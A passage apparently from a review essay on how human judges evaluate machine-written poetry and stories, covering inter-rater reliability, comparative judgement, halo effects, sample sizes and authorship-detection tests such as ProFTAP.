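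In a pairwise comparison, a judge must pick one poem even when the preference is slight, so two judges who would both have given each poem a 4 on a five-point scale can still make opposite choices. *Readers Prefer* reports a kappa of 0.41 for trained readers' choices about quality, which is not directly comparable with a kappa calculated from five-point scores.

### One judge or a whole panel

Reliability can refer to one judge's scores or to the average of a panel, and the two figures can be far apart. If one judge's reliability is ρ, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k similar judges:

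panel reliability = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With ρ at 0.3 and ten judges, this is 3 / 3.7, or about 0.81. Averaging helps because one judge's quirks partly cancel another's.

| One judge | Three judges | Ten judges | Thirty judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

The 0.81 is the expected correlation between the average scores of two panels of ten judges. The scores of individual judges still correlate at only 0.3. If quality follows a bell curve, two judges will disagree about which of two random poems is better roughly 40 per cent of the time, and two panels will disagree about 20 per cent of the time.

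A panel's average rating can be stable even when nobody holds the average opinion. If 60 per cent of readers love rhymed verse and 40 per cent hate it, every large sample of readers will, on average, rate rhymed poems slightly above the middle of the scale, and the panel's reliability will be high. Reading that average as a shared mild liking for rhyme would be a mistake, because every reader either loves it or hates it.

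Even seven judges may be too few to give reliable scores. *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019) compared two separate sets of quality judgements for short arguments, with at least seven judgements per argument in each set. The two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.53. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the reliability of a single judge was about 0.14 at most.

### Digital poems

In *Evaluating digital poetry*, Lamb, Brown and Clarke (2016) tried the Consensual Assessment Technique on 30 poems that people had made with varying amounts of computer help. The seven judges were graduate students in experimental digital media. Lamb and colleagues call them quasi-experts because they practised this kind of art but were still in training. The judges scored each poem's creativity from 1 to 5.

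Lamb and colleagues found an intraclass correlation of 0.18 among their judges. When they shuffled the scores 10,000 times, the correlations were around zero with a standard deviation of 0.04, so the judges agreed more than they would have by chance. But the usual standard for this technique is 0.7 to 0.9, and they concluded that their result fell far short.

That comparison is probably too harsh. One would expect a standard deviation of 0.04 for a coefficient that describes a single judge, while the usual standard normally describes a panel. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of seven such judges has a reliability of about 0.61, and the average of eleven would exceed 0.7.

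The judges agreed much more about the seven poems with the highest average scores and the seven with the lowest, for which the intraclass correlation was 0.73. The correlation did not rise when the researchers picked the extremes from shuffled scores, so chance doesn't explain the increase. Some increase was still to be expected, because these 14 poems differed more from one another than the full set did, and larger differences raise any intraclass correlation when they are real.

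The same effect matters for machine writing in general. Judges can easily agree when a program writes gibberish and the human baseline is good. As programs improve and their texts get closer in quality to the human ones, agreement will tend to fall, even if the judges are just as careful.

The judges' comments conflicted even on the highest- and lowest-rated poems. One of the seven lowest-rated, which a program had assembled from tweets, got a 1 from a judge who found it random and meaningless. Another judge gave it a 5 and interpreted it at length as a satire on contemporary culture. Lamb and colleagues think the judges disagreed partly because digital poetry is new and the poets were attempting very different things, whereas the technique is usually applied to similar works, such as collages by schoolchildren.

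### Stories rated by crowds and teachers

Karpinska and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Three workers rated each of 200 short human-written stories from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, relevance and likability. The researchers ran the same task on three weekdays with different workers each time, and had other workers rate stories by GPT-2.

| Raters | Stories | Coherence | Alpha | Likability | Alpha |
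|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, day 1 | Human | 4.11 | 0.14 | 3.37 | 0.11 |
| Workers, day 2 | Human | 3.92 | −0.03 | 3.73 | −0.04 |
| Workers, day 3 | Human | 4.05 | 0.13 | 3.42 | 0.07 |
| Other workers | GPT-2 | 3.82 | 0.05 | 3.42 | 0.02 |
| Workers who saw both | Human | 3.83 | 0.07 | 3.48 | 0.03 |
| Workers who saw both | GPT-2 | 3.39 | 0.04 | 2.99 | −0.04 |
| Teachers | Human | 4.38 | 0.14 | 3.69 | −0.01 |
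| Teachers | GPT-2 | 3.73 | 0.17 | 2.96 | −0.07 |

Workers rated the human stories slightly less likable than GPT-2's on the first day, much more likable on the second and exactly as likable on the third. Many workers can't have read the stories properly. When the researchers removed everyone who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a story, they lost about 42 per cent of the ratings on average.

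Workers who saw a human story and a GPT-2 story together clearly preferred the human ones, yet their alphas were as low as before. The teachers also clearly preferred the human stories, though their alphas for likability were below zero. The researchers calculated alpha separately for human and machine stories, so the low values mean that judges didn't agree on which stories within each group were better. But each group's average comes from 600 ratings, enough to reveal a difference between the groups. Low agreement about single texts therefore doesn't invalidate a comparison of programs, but it makes a ranking of individual stories nearly worthless.

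### Korean essays

In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, Park and Han (2026) analysed the scores that three undergraduates in Korean language and literature gave to 30 argumentative school essays. Students wrote six of the essays, and four language models wrote six each. The undergraduates scored the essays on 16 criteria worth 100 points in total.

| Reader | Students | GPT-4o | Qwen2 | Solar | Llama 3.1 |
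|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.67 | 76.50 | 82.00 | 74.00 | 70.00 |
| 2 | 55.33 | 73.67 | 72.50 | 64.67 | 69.67 |
| 3 | 54.33 | 72.17 | 73.33 | 64.33 | 68.67 |

All three readers placed the students last by a wide margin, but they ordered the models differently. Reader 2 put GPT-4o first, and the other two put Qwen2 first. Only Reader 1 put Solar ahead of Llama 3.1.

The intraclass correlation for the total score was 0.605 for one reader and 0.821 for the average of three. Some of that agreement comes from the large gap between students and models. The gaps between the models are much smaller, so the panel may be less reliable at judging which model writes best.

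The total also hides readers' disagreement on particular criteria. For creative content the correlation was 0.185 for one reader and 0.405 for three, and for natural Korean phrasing it was 0.091 and 0.231. Reader 1 scored every model above the students on phrasing, while Reader 2 did the reverse. Spelling and formal register, by contrast, accounted for 44.7 per cent of the gap in the total, and the spelling criterion only required readers to count errors.

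The readers weren't fully blind, because they had helped write the criteria after learning who wrote an earlier batch of essays, and they guessed each essay's source while scoring it. A shared suspicion about the source could have made their scores more alike. School essays also differ greatly from poems, but five judges of Korean poetry showed a similar pattern. They all placed ordinary machine poems last but disagreed about whether human poems came first.

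### Reliability when judges only compare

Schools and examination boards have used pairwise comparison to mark essays, and call it comparative judgement. Their researchers have studied its reliability in much more detail than researchers on machine poetry have. The usual measure, scale separation reliability, starts from the strengths that the Bradley–Terry model estimates:

SSR = (SD² − MSE) / SD²

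SD² is the variance of the estimated strengths, and MSE is the average of their squared standard errors. If the variance is 4 and the average squared error is 0.8, the result is 0.8, which means that 80 per cent of the spread between essays appears to be real and the rest is error.

A more transparent method is to split the judges at random into two groups, fit the model to each group's choices, correlate the two sets of strengths, and repeat this many times. The correlation is usually too low because each group provides only half the data. The Spearman–Brown formula with k = 2 roughly corrects for this.

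Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, recalculated scale separation and split-half reliability for 101 sets of comparisons, mostly from education. The median scale separation was 0.91, and the median split-half reliability was 0.79, or 0.88 after the correction. They recommend collecting at least ten times as many comparisons as there are texts, so 50 poems would need 500, and aiming for a scale separation of at least 0.8. Both measures describe the whole panel's scale, so they aren't comparable with a kappa for two judges.

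Three of the lowest values came from members of the public comparing cold-brew coffee, ice cream and pizza, and stayed below 0.8 even with more than 100 comparisons per item. Kinnear and colleagues suggest that people like different foods, although the small number of comparisons each person made, three to five, may also have contributed. Personal taste may likewise affect judgements of poems more than judgements of geography essays.

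### How choosing pairs can inflate reliability

In adaptive comparative judgement, software uses the results so far to pair essays that seem close in quality, because comparing a brilliant essay with a terrible one gives little information. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, had 23 teachers and examiners compare 564 geography essays this way and reported a reliability of 0.97.

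Reliability figures from adaptive comparative judgement can be misleading. Bramley and Wheadon (2015) simulated the procedure in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* and found that reliability could exceed 0.8 even when the choices were random. If an essay wins its first few comparisons by luck, the software pairs it mainly with other early winners. It is rarely compared with the early losers again, so the gap between them goes uncorrected. The estimated strengths spread out, and the reliability formula counts the extra spread as real differences in quality.

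The inflation also occurs with real judges. *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement* (Vitello and Bramley, 2017) reports a reliability of 0.97 for an adaptive study of English essays. Reliability was 0.82 when judges compared every possible pair in a subset of the essays, and 0.70 in a separate non-adaptive study. Yet the non-adaptive scale matched an examiner's marks slightly better. Researchers can still choose pairs of poems adaptively to save effort, but they should check reliability with a separate group of judges or with randomly chosen pairs.

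### Noise or taste

Researchers who regard disagreement as noise try to reduce it by training judges, removing careless ones and averaging over more people. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) objects that this approach assumes a single correct answer. A poem may have no single correct rating, in which case reducing disagreement would hide real differences of taste.

Some disagreement is noise. Two of the teachers in the study by Karpinska and colleagues rated 60 disputed cases again without seeing their earlier scores. The disagreement disappeared in about 20 per cent of them, which the researchers put down to honest lapses. The teachers then discussed the rest and reached a consensus on about 80 per cent, though one may just have persuaded the other. These cases concerned grammar, coherence and relevance. The researchers left out likability because it was too subjective,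 so the results are little evidence about taste.

Asking judges to score the same poems twice can show whether they disagree because their tastes differ or because they score carelessly. Suppose one judge loves rhyme and scores five poems 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, while another dislikes it and scores them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. A month later, both give the same scores again. Each judge is perfectly reliable, but they disagree completely, and every poem averages 3. If both had picked numbers at random, the averages would also have been around 3, but neither judge's second scores would have resembled the first.

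Most real judges are somewhere in between, and a standard formula estimates how similar their tastes would be without the noise:

correlation of tastes = correlation between judges / √(consistency of judge 1 × consistency of judge 2)

Consistency here is the correlation between a judge's two sets of scores. If two judges correlate at 0.3 and each has a consistency of 0.4, their tastes correlate at 0.75 and most of the disagreement is noise. If each has a consistency of 0.9, their tastes correlate at only 0.33, and better instructions won't raise agreement much.

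Researchers rarely report how often judges agree with themselves. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, found only 56 papers that did so, out of more than 80,000 in the main archive of research on language technology. In the same study, 16 online workers labelled short texts, for example as offensive or not, and labelled them again two weeks later. They repeated their own answers 74 per cent of the time and matched one another's 67 per cent of the time. Since the workers were often inconsistent with themselves, much of the disagreement between them was probably noise. However, earlier judges had disagreed on these texts, so they were harder than average.

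Abercrombie and colleagues found no support for their proposal that a text is subjective when judges disagree but are each consistent, and ambiguous when judges are inconsistent. In their test, two researchers classified the texts as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, and these classes had no significant relation to how consistent the workers were or how much they agreed.

Judges are more consistent with themselves in other tasks. In one test in *Contrastive ESA* (2026), a machine translation study, two scores by the same judge differed by an average of 5.9 points out of 100, while scores by two different judges differed by an average of 15.9. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of pairs of model-written answers. Their ratings were highly consistent when they saw a pair again in reverse order, but agreement between raters,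 measured by alpha, was 0.61 for similarity of form and only 0.33 for similarity of meaning.

In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had an expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label what each segment did in the story. Months later, the expert divided the myths in much the same places but labelled the segments differently. The study had only one reader, but it suggests that even a careful reader's interpretation can change over time.

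Judges may differ consistently because of taste, but also because one is stricter or lacks a skill, since both strictness and a missing skill can persist from one occasion to the next.

### How many judges and how many texts

A program's average score depends on which poems the researcher happened to collect and which judges happened to read them. If every judge reads every poem, the uncertainty in the average is roughly

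standard error = √(a²/n + b²/m + c²/(nm))

for n poems and m judges. Here a is how much the program's poems vary in quality, b is how much judges vary in their general opinion of the program's work, and c is the remaining variation in single ratings. With a at 0.6 points, b at 0.3 and c at 1, a thousand ratings give very different precision depending on how the researcher collects them:

| Poems | Judges | Ratings | Standard error |
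|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.12 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 0.14 |

With five poems, the 95 per cent interval is about half a point either way, and adding judges barely narrows it. Even with a million readers, the standard error would be 0.27, because the program might have written five unusually good poems. Treating the thousand ratings as independent would give a standard error of about 0.04, which is far too small. Park and Han likewise note that their 210 judgements by three readers are not 210 independent observations.

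Porter and Machery's rating experiment had 696 readers but only ten poems, five of them by ChatGPT-3.5. It measured opinions of those ten poems very precisely, but it is much weaker evidence about the program's poetry in general. The studies with one professor or one novelist covered many texts but had only one judge.

Small panels are common. According to *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), 39 per cent of the papers in one survey of text generation used one to five judges. Karpinska and colleagues reviewed 45 papers that used Mechanical Turk for open-ended writing and found that the most common numbers were three raters per text and 100 texts. Fourteen of the papers didn't report how many raters they had.

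Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect a real difference. Researchers usually aim for 80 per cent. If readers prefer one program's poems 70 per cent of the time, a study needs about 47 independent comparisons to reach that level. It needs about 194 if the preference is 60 per cent, and about 780 if it is 55 per cent. The comparisons should use nearly as many different pairs of poems, because twenty people who compare the same two poems mostly provide evidence about those two poems.

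## Whether the scores measure literary quality

Judges can agree closely on scores that do not measure literary quality. The three judges who scored Arabic verse for *Shaer* had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.90 for coherence and about 0.75 for meaning, fluency and poeticness. They applied the written rubrics in much the same way, but the rubrics may leave out what makes a poem worth reading. A larger panel would make the average scores more stable but would not correct such an omission.

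### One impression behind every score

A reader who loves a poem's opening image may give the poem high marks for everything, including its rhymes. Psychologists call this the halo effect. If the effect is strong, separate scores for fluency, imagery and emotion all reflect the same opinion.

Chaudhuri, Dooley and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Poetic Creativity*, studied what predicts readers' ratings of a poem's creativity. They recruited 129 people online and analysed the answers of 96, after excluding 30 who took more than two hours and three who gave identical answers throughout. Each person read 36 English poems, all by human poets, without titles or poets' names. After each poem they rated, on scales from 1 to 7, its clarity, its aesthetic appeal, how positive it made them feel, how strongly it stirred them, how surprising it was and, last, how creative it was.

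All the ratings were positively correlated with one another. The correlations with creativity were 0.66 for aesthetic appeal, 0.60 for positive feeling, 0.52 for surprise, 0.47 for strength of feeling and 0.42 for clarity. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how far several questions behave like a single scale, was 0.87. Researchers usually welcome a high alpha, but these questions were meant to measure six different things.

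This looks like a halo, but there are innocent explanations. A good poet tends to do several things well at once. The correlations also pool all the readers, so people who mark everything generously push them up. To remove that generosity, the researchers measured each score from the reader's own average. They then estimated how much creativity rose when one other rating went up by a point and the rest stayed the same:

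| Rating | Readers without an English degree | Readers with one |
|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic appeal | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Surprise | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Positive feeling | 0.20 | 0.12 |

Together these three ratings accounted for about a third of the variation in creativity scores. The differences between the two groups were small, and they disappeared when the researchers instead defined experts as the 21 people who had been involved with poetry for at least ten years. Appeal was the best predictor under both definitions. But readers always answered the questions in the same order, so some may have chosen a creativity score to match the appeal score they had just given.

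Evidence from stories is mixed. In *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics* (2022), correlations between six criteria ranged from 0.16 to 0.62 across individual stories, and the researchers concluded that the criteria measure different things. But when they averaged each program's scores, programs that scored above or below their rivals on one criterion tended to do so on all six. A lead on all six criteria is therefore much weaker evidence of a program's superiority than six independent results would be.

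If judges rank texts separately for each criterion, a halo would show up as the same order every time, but it couldn't be detected in a single overall ranking. The most direct test is to spoil the rhymes in half the copies of a poem, leave the images alone, and see whether the imagery score falls. The Finnish dialect experiment came close, since respelling the poems without replacing a word lowered the scores for evoking images, but dialect may really have made the images harder to picture. A simpler precaution is to have different people judge each quality, or at least to ask about each in a separate task, which raised agreement on overall quality in the RankME study.

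### Easy, familiar and quickly read

Clarity added nothing to Chaudhuri's predictions of creativity once appeal, surprise and feeling were in the model. Readers may still have found clear poems more appealing and therefore judged them more creative, since clarity had a correlation of 0.57 with appeal. The published correlations imply that holding appeal constant shrinks the correlation between clarity and creativity from 0.42 to about 0.07.

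Clarity can be a virtue, but readers can also mistake the effort of reading a poem for a fault in it. Davis quotes Porter and Machery's observation that their readers complained "doesn't make sense" more often about human poems than about machine ones. On a rating scale, a poem that readers didn't understand gets low marks for beauty and depth as well as clarity. In a ranking, it places low, and the result doesn't show that the judges were confused. Researchers could give half the readers a short note explaining the allusions. If those readers score the poem much higher, the original score mostly reflected whether readers had understood it. Researchers could also print the same poem in a hard-to-read typeface for some readers, since the wording couldn't explain any drop in score.

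Surprise can be a misleading sign of quality, because a text can be surprising by being incoherent. *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative* (2025) found that readers rated real stories well above generated ones for coherence, fairness and enjoyment, but that surprise ratings did not clearly differ between the two. The researchers suggest that both clever misdirection and muddle surprised readers. Chaudhuri's readers judged only human poems, most of them well known. Surprise usually serves a purpose in such poems, so it may be a worse sign of creativity in a program's output.

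Familiarity also makes reading easier. Chaudhuri's poems included "Ozymandias", Shakespeare's Sonnet 116 and Robert Frost's "Stopping by Woods on a Snowy Evening", which many people would recognise without a title. The researchers did not ask readers whether they recognised the poems, and list this as a limitation. Readers can also be familiar with a type of poem, such as rhymed four-line stanzas, and prefer a new example because it looks the way they expect a poem to look. Either kind of familiarity could raise a poem's rating or lead readers to choose it in a comparison. Asking readers which poems they knew helps identify the first kind, though people who know a poem may also like poetry more. A cleaner test would show some readers an obscure poem a week in advance and see whether they then rate it higher than readers who are new to it.

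Many experiments give readers little time. Chaudhuri's readers saw each poem for 30 seconds. That is enough to look twice at a poem of average length (71 words), but W. H. Auden's "Funeral Blues" has 136 words, and reading it once in that time requires about 270 words a minute. The results were similar when the researchers included the slow participants they had excluded, but those participants had also seen each poem for only 30 seconds. The problem should be taken seriously because story readers in Sathya and colleagues' study changed their ratings substantially on reflection. Researchers could test for it with poems by having one group rate them after a single reading and another after three readings on different days. If the second group rated difficult poems higher and simple poems lower than the first group did, that would show that single readings favour simple poems. A ranking would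 show the difference only if it was large enough to change the order of the poems.

### Questions that don't fit the program

Suppose researchers build a program to control metre and rhyme, then ask people whether its poems are fluent and poetic. Hämäläinen and Alnajjar (2021), in *The Great Misalignment Problem in Human Evaluation of NLP Methods*, use this example to illustrate a mismatch between how researchers define a problem, what their program does and what they ask judges. They randomly chose ten papers that used human evaluation from ACL 2020, the leading conference on language technology. Six papers did not define the problem. Only two had judges assess what the method modelled, and only one was consistent across all three. That paper studied the inner workings of neural networks rather than trying to generate better text.

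Ten papers is a small sample, and they covered many tasks besides creative writing. Hämäläinen and Alnajjar also overstate the problem when they say that results from a mismatched evaluation can't be reproducible. Another panel might well give the same scores, but a high score still wouldn't show that the new component works.

Ratings at least show which questions the researchers asked, so a reader can spot the mismatch. An overall ranking combines all qualities into one judgement, and a program may win because of its training data rather than its treatment of metre. The obvious test is to remove the metre component. The professor rated the versions of Deep-speare without the metre and rhyme components far lower on rhyme but about the same on metre, so the scores gave no sign that the metre component helped.

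The usual remedy, which *From NLG Evaluation to Modern Student Assessment in the Era of ChatGPT* (2025) repeats, is to define the problem first, choose a method and questions that match it, and publish the wording of the questions and the choice of judges. *Let's FACE it. Finnish Poetry Generation with Aesthetics and Framing* tried this by using a published theory of computational creativity as its definition and organising the evaluation around the theory's parts.

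But questions matched to the program don't necessarily measure literary quality. If the professor who rated Deep-speare's poems had scored only metre and rhyme, nobody would have learned how far the poems fell short on readability and emotion, which no component was built to improve. A general language model has no component for metre, so its evaluators have to choose questions that test the claim they want to make. Asking whether a poem follows the rules of a sonnet, for example, doesn't show whether it is a good one.

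### Asking only whether a person wrote it

Some researchers avoid the question of quality. Deng, Yang and Wang (2024), in *Can AI Write Classical Chinese Poetry like Humans?*, argue that nobody has settled what a good poem is, so evaluators should ask whether machine poems can be told apart from human ones. Their method, ProFTAP, adapts the Feigenbaum test, a version of the Turing test that tests whether a computer can pass as an expert in some field.

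Researchers drew 110 poems at random from Souyun, a database of about a million classical Chinese poems, and had ten systems write a poem for each title. They used software to remove explanations from the output, and regenerated any poem that shared two consecutive lines with the database. Thirteen judges, most of whom had studied classical Chinese poetics or a closely related subject, read the poems in shuffled order and gave each a probability from 0 to 1 that a human wrote it.

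The researchers summarised these answers with the area under the curve, or AUC. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen human poem gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen machine poem, with ties counting half:

AUC = P(human higher) + ½ P(equal)

The AUC is the share of pairs, each made up of one human and one machine poem, in which the human poem scores higher. If three human poems score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and three machine poems score 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the human poem is higher in six of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.67. An AUC of 1 means the judges always put the human poem higher, and 0.5 means they did no better than chance. The last column below leaves out poems with unusual line lengths.

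| System | AUC | AUC, usual line lengths only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-72B-Poet | 0.541 | 0.525 |
| Jiuge | 0.632 | 0.646 |
| Xunzi-7B-Chat | 0.633 | 0.578 |
| Qwen-72B-Chat | 0.641 | 0.571 |
| GPT-4 | 0.670 | 0.623 |
| Ernie-Bot-4.0 | 0.732 | 0.741 |
| Qwen-14B-Chat | 0.784 | 0.717 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.874 | 0.809 |
| Yi-34B-Chat | 0.889 | 0.699 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 0.913 | 0.822 |

Qwen-72B-Poet, which came closest to 0.5, was the researchers' own model, trained further on Souyun's poems. Jiuge is an older specialised program. The other eight were general chatbots and a model trained on ancient Chinese texts. Their prompt was to make people believe that a real human had written the poem, so their task was not simply to write well.

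Deng and colleagues also compared the human and machine poems title by title. The p-value was 0.058 for Qwen-72B-Poet and 0.0003 or less for every other system. If judges really couldn't tell the difference, a gap at least as large as Qwen-72B-Poet's would appear only about 6 per cent of the time, so the result is weak evidence of a difference. It is no evidence for their conclusion that their model's poems are nearly indistinguishable from human ones.

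With 110 poems on each side, the 95 per cent interval for an AUC of 0.541 runs from roughly 0.46 to 0.62, assuming the poems are independent. The data are compatible with guessing and also with a gap nearly as large as Jiuge's. To show equivalence, researchers have to decide beforehand which range of AUCs covers differences too small to matter, then show that the whole interval falls inside that range. If they chose 0.45 to 0.55, they would need about 700 poems from each side for an 80 per cent chance of success, even if the two sets were indistinguishable.

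### Is guessing the author more objective?

Deng and colleagues call ProFTAP more objective than scoring poeticness or coherence, which people interpret differently. They have a point, because every poem has a known author and a judge's guess can be right or wrong. Judges also answer one question instead of four or five. But they are asked whether a person or a machine wrote the poem, which is a different question from how good it is.

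A dull poem can pass as human because random poems from a database of a million include plenty of ordinary verse, and a program that imitates ordinary verse will get an AUC close to 0.5. That is the best possible result, so a program cannot earn credit for writing better than people did. An original poem can fail if it is unlike anything the judges associate with human poets. The scores may also partly reflect line lengths rather than literary quality. Yi-34B-Chat's AUC fell from 0.889 to 0.699 without the poems of unusual length, so judges seem to have identified many of its poems by their shape on the page.

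The result also depends on which other poems are in the pool, as it does in a ranking. Machines wrote 1,100 of the 1,210 poems. A competent poem by Qwen-72B-Poet may have looked more human beside weaker ones by ChatGLM3-6B than it would have among human poems alone.

Whether machine-written poems are indistinguishable from human ones depends on the readers as well as the poems. Porter and Machery's participants did slightly worse than chance at telling them apart, yet Davis found that a simple rule sorts about 88 per cent of the same poems correctly. The rule attributes a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas rhymed AABB or ABAB. People who had seen a few labelled examples would probably have worked out the rule.

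Some researchers draw very large conclusions from readers' poor guesses about whether a person or a machine wrote a poem. In *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry* (2026), 16 readers correctly identified 45 per cent of machine poems and 42.5 per cent of human ones. The paper takes this as proof of "absolute stylistic balance" and stresses that nobody detected 30 of the machine poems. But at that success rate, two readers of the same machine poem would both miss it about 30 per cent of the time by chance. *Creating a digital poet* is more careful. Its 50 humanities students and graduates labelled 54 per cent of human poems and 52 per cent of machine poems as human, and the researchers say explicitly that this doesn't establish equal literary value. It doesn't establish equal detectability either, because the interval for the difference runs from about −14 to +18 percentage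 points.

Guesses about authorship are also linked to taste. In Chen and colleagues' reanalysis of Porter and Machery's data, a reader was 11.5 percentage points more likely to call a poem human for each extra point they gave it on a seven-point quality scale. They found the same pattern in an online test in which more than 11,000 people judged 50 pictures. People were 22 percentage points more likely to call a picture human if they had picked it as their favourite. In the Czech study, *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?*, readers gave poems they took for human 2.5 out of 4 for imagination and 2.4 for making sense, compared with 1.6 and 1.3 for poems they took for machine-written.

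Believing that a person wrote a text may affect how much judges enjoy it, or the reverse. Chen and colleagues add that a sense of intention or some other factor may produce both, or that people may just want their answers to be consistent. In any of these cases, the probability a judge assigns to human authorship is partly a rating of the text's quality, made without a rubric.

### The objection to rating poetry at all

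An article in The Bookseller, a British book trade magazine, argues that the measure of poetry is enjoyment rather than ratings, and that a test is a poor setting for reading for pleasure. Under test conditions, it says, people will naturally pick the smooth poem that fits their idea of what poetry should be.

The point about conditions is good. Someone who scores ten poems in a row on 14 qualities isn't reading the way people read at home, and a score given a minute after reading can't show whether a poem will stay with the reader for twenty years. The point about enjoyment is weaker, because researchers can ask about enjoyment, as they did in the Czech study. The article itself proposes finding out whether Porter and Machery's participants now enjoy poetry more or know more about it, which would also be a measurement.

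The claim that machines write good poems needs evidence, and so does the claim that they can't. To support its claim that ChatGPT can only imitate, the article quotes one poem and mocks the slippers in it. A blind panel's judgement of fifty poems is better evidence than a hostile reader's judgement of one, even if the panel was asked crude questions.

### Critics, editors and second readings

Written criticism can give reasons that others can check. Davis's essay quotes lines such as "That helps us to cope and to cope", and a reader can see at once what is wrong with them. But Davis knew which poems were ChatGPT's, and critics find banality more easily when they are looking for it.

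Critics can be unreliable even when they don't know who wrote a work. In *Practical Criticism* (1929), I. A. Richards describes asking students to write about 13 unsigned poems. Davis quotes George Orwell's summary, in which the students praised what Orwell considered bombast by Alfred Noyes and showed little enthusiasm for a John Donne sonnet. One called a Gerard Manley Hopkins poem the worst they had ever read. The students' comments reveal how they went wrong, which an average score would not. A study can collect both scores and comments, and Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite earlier work showing that a written reason for each judgement makes the decision easier to check. Published reviews are riskier evidence because a paper can quote them selectively. Hämäläinen and Alnajjar found that the one paper in their survey to rely on critics, about an improvised theatre show, printed only selected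 quotations.

Editors risk money and reputation when they choose what to publish, unlike people answering a questionnaire. In *Creating a digital poet*, GPT-4 received seven months of workshop-style criticism from experts. E-vrit has since published a book of the model's poems in Hebrew, after an editor there removed a few and changed the order of others. But this is one decision about one book, and the novelty of a machine author may have been part of its appeal. Where a poem is published is also a debatable standard of quality. Submitting human and machine poems anonymously to the same magazines would provide better evidence, if the editors had agreed to take part and didn't know which were which.

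Measuring rereading would come closest to what The Bookseller's article asks for. Researchers could give people a small unsigned collection of human and machine poems for a month, then record which ones they went back to, showed to someone else and could still quote. The study would be slow, and people would remember a catchy jingle as well as a great poem, so researchers would still have to ask why they returned to the ones they did.
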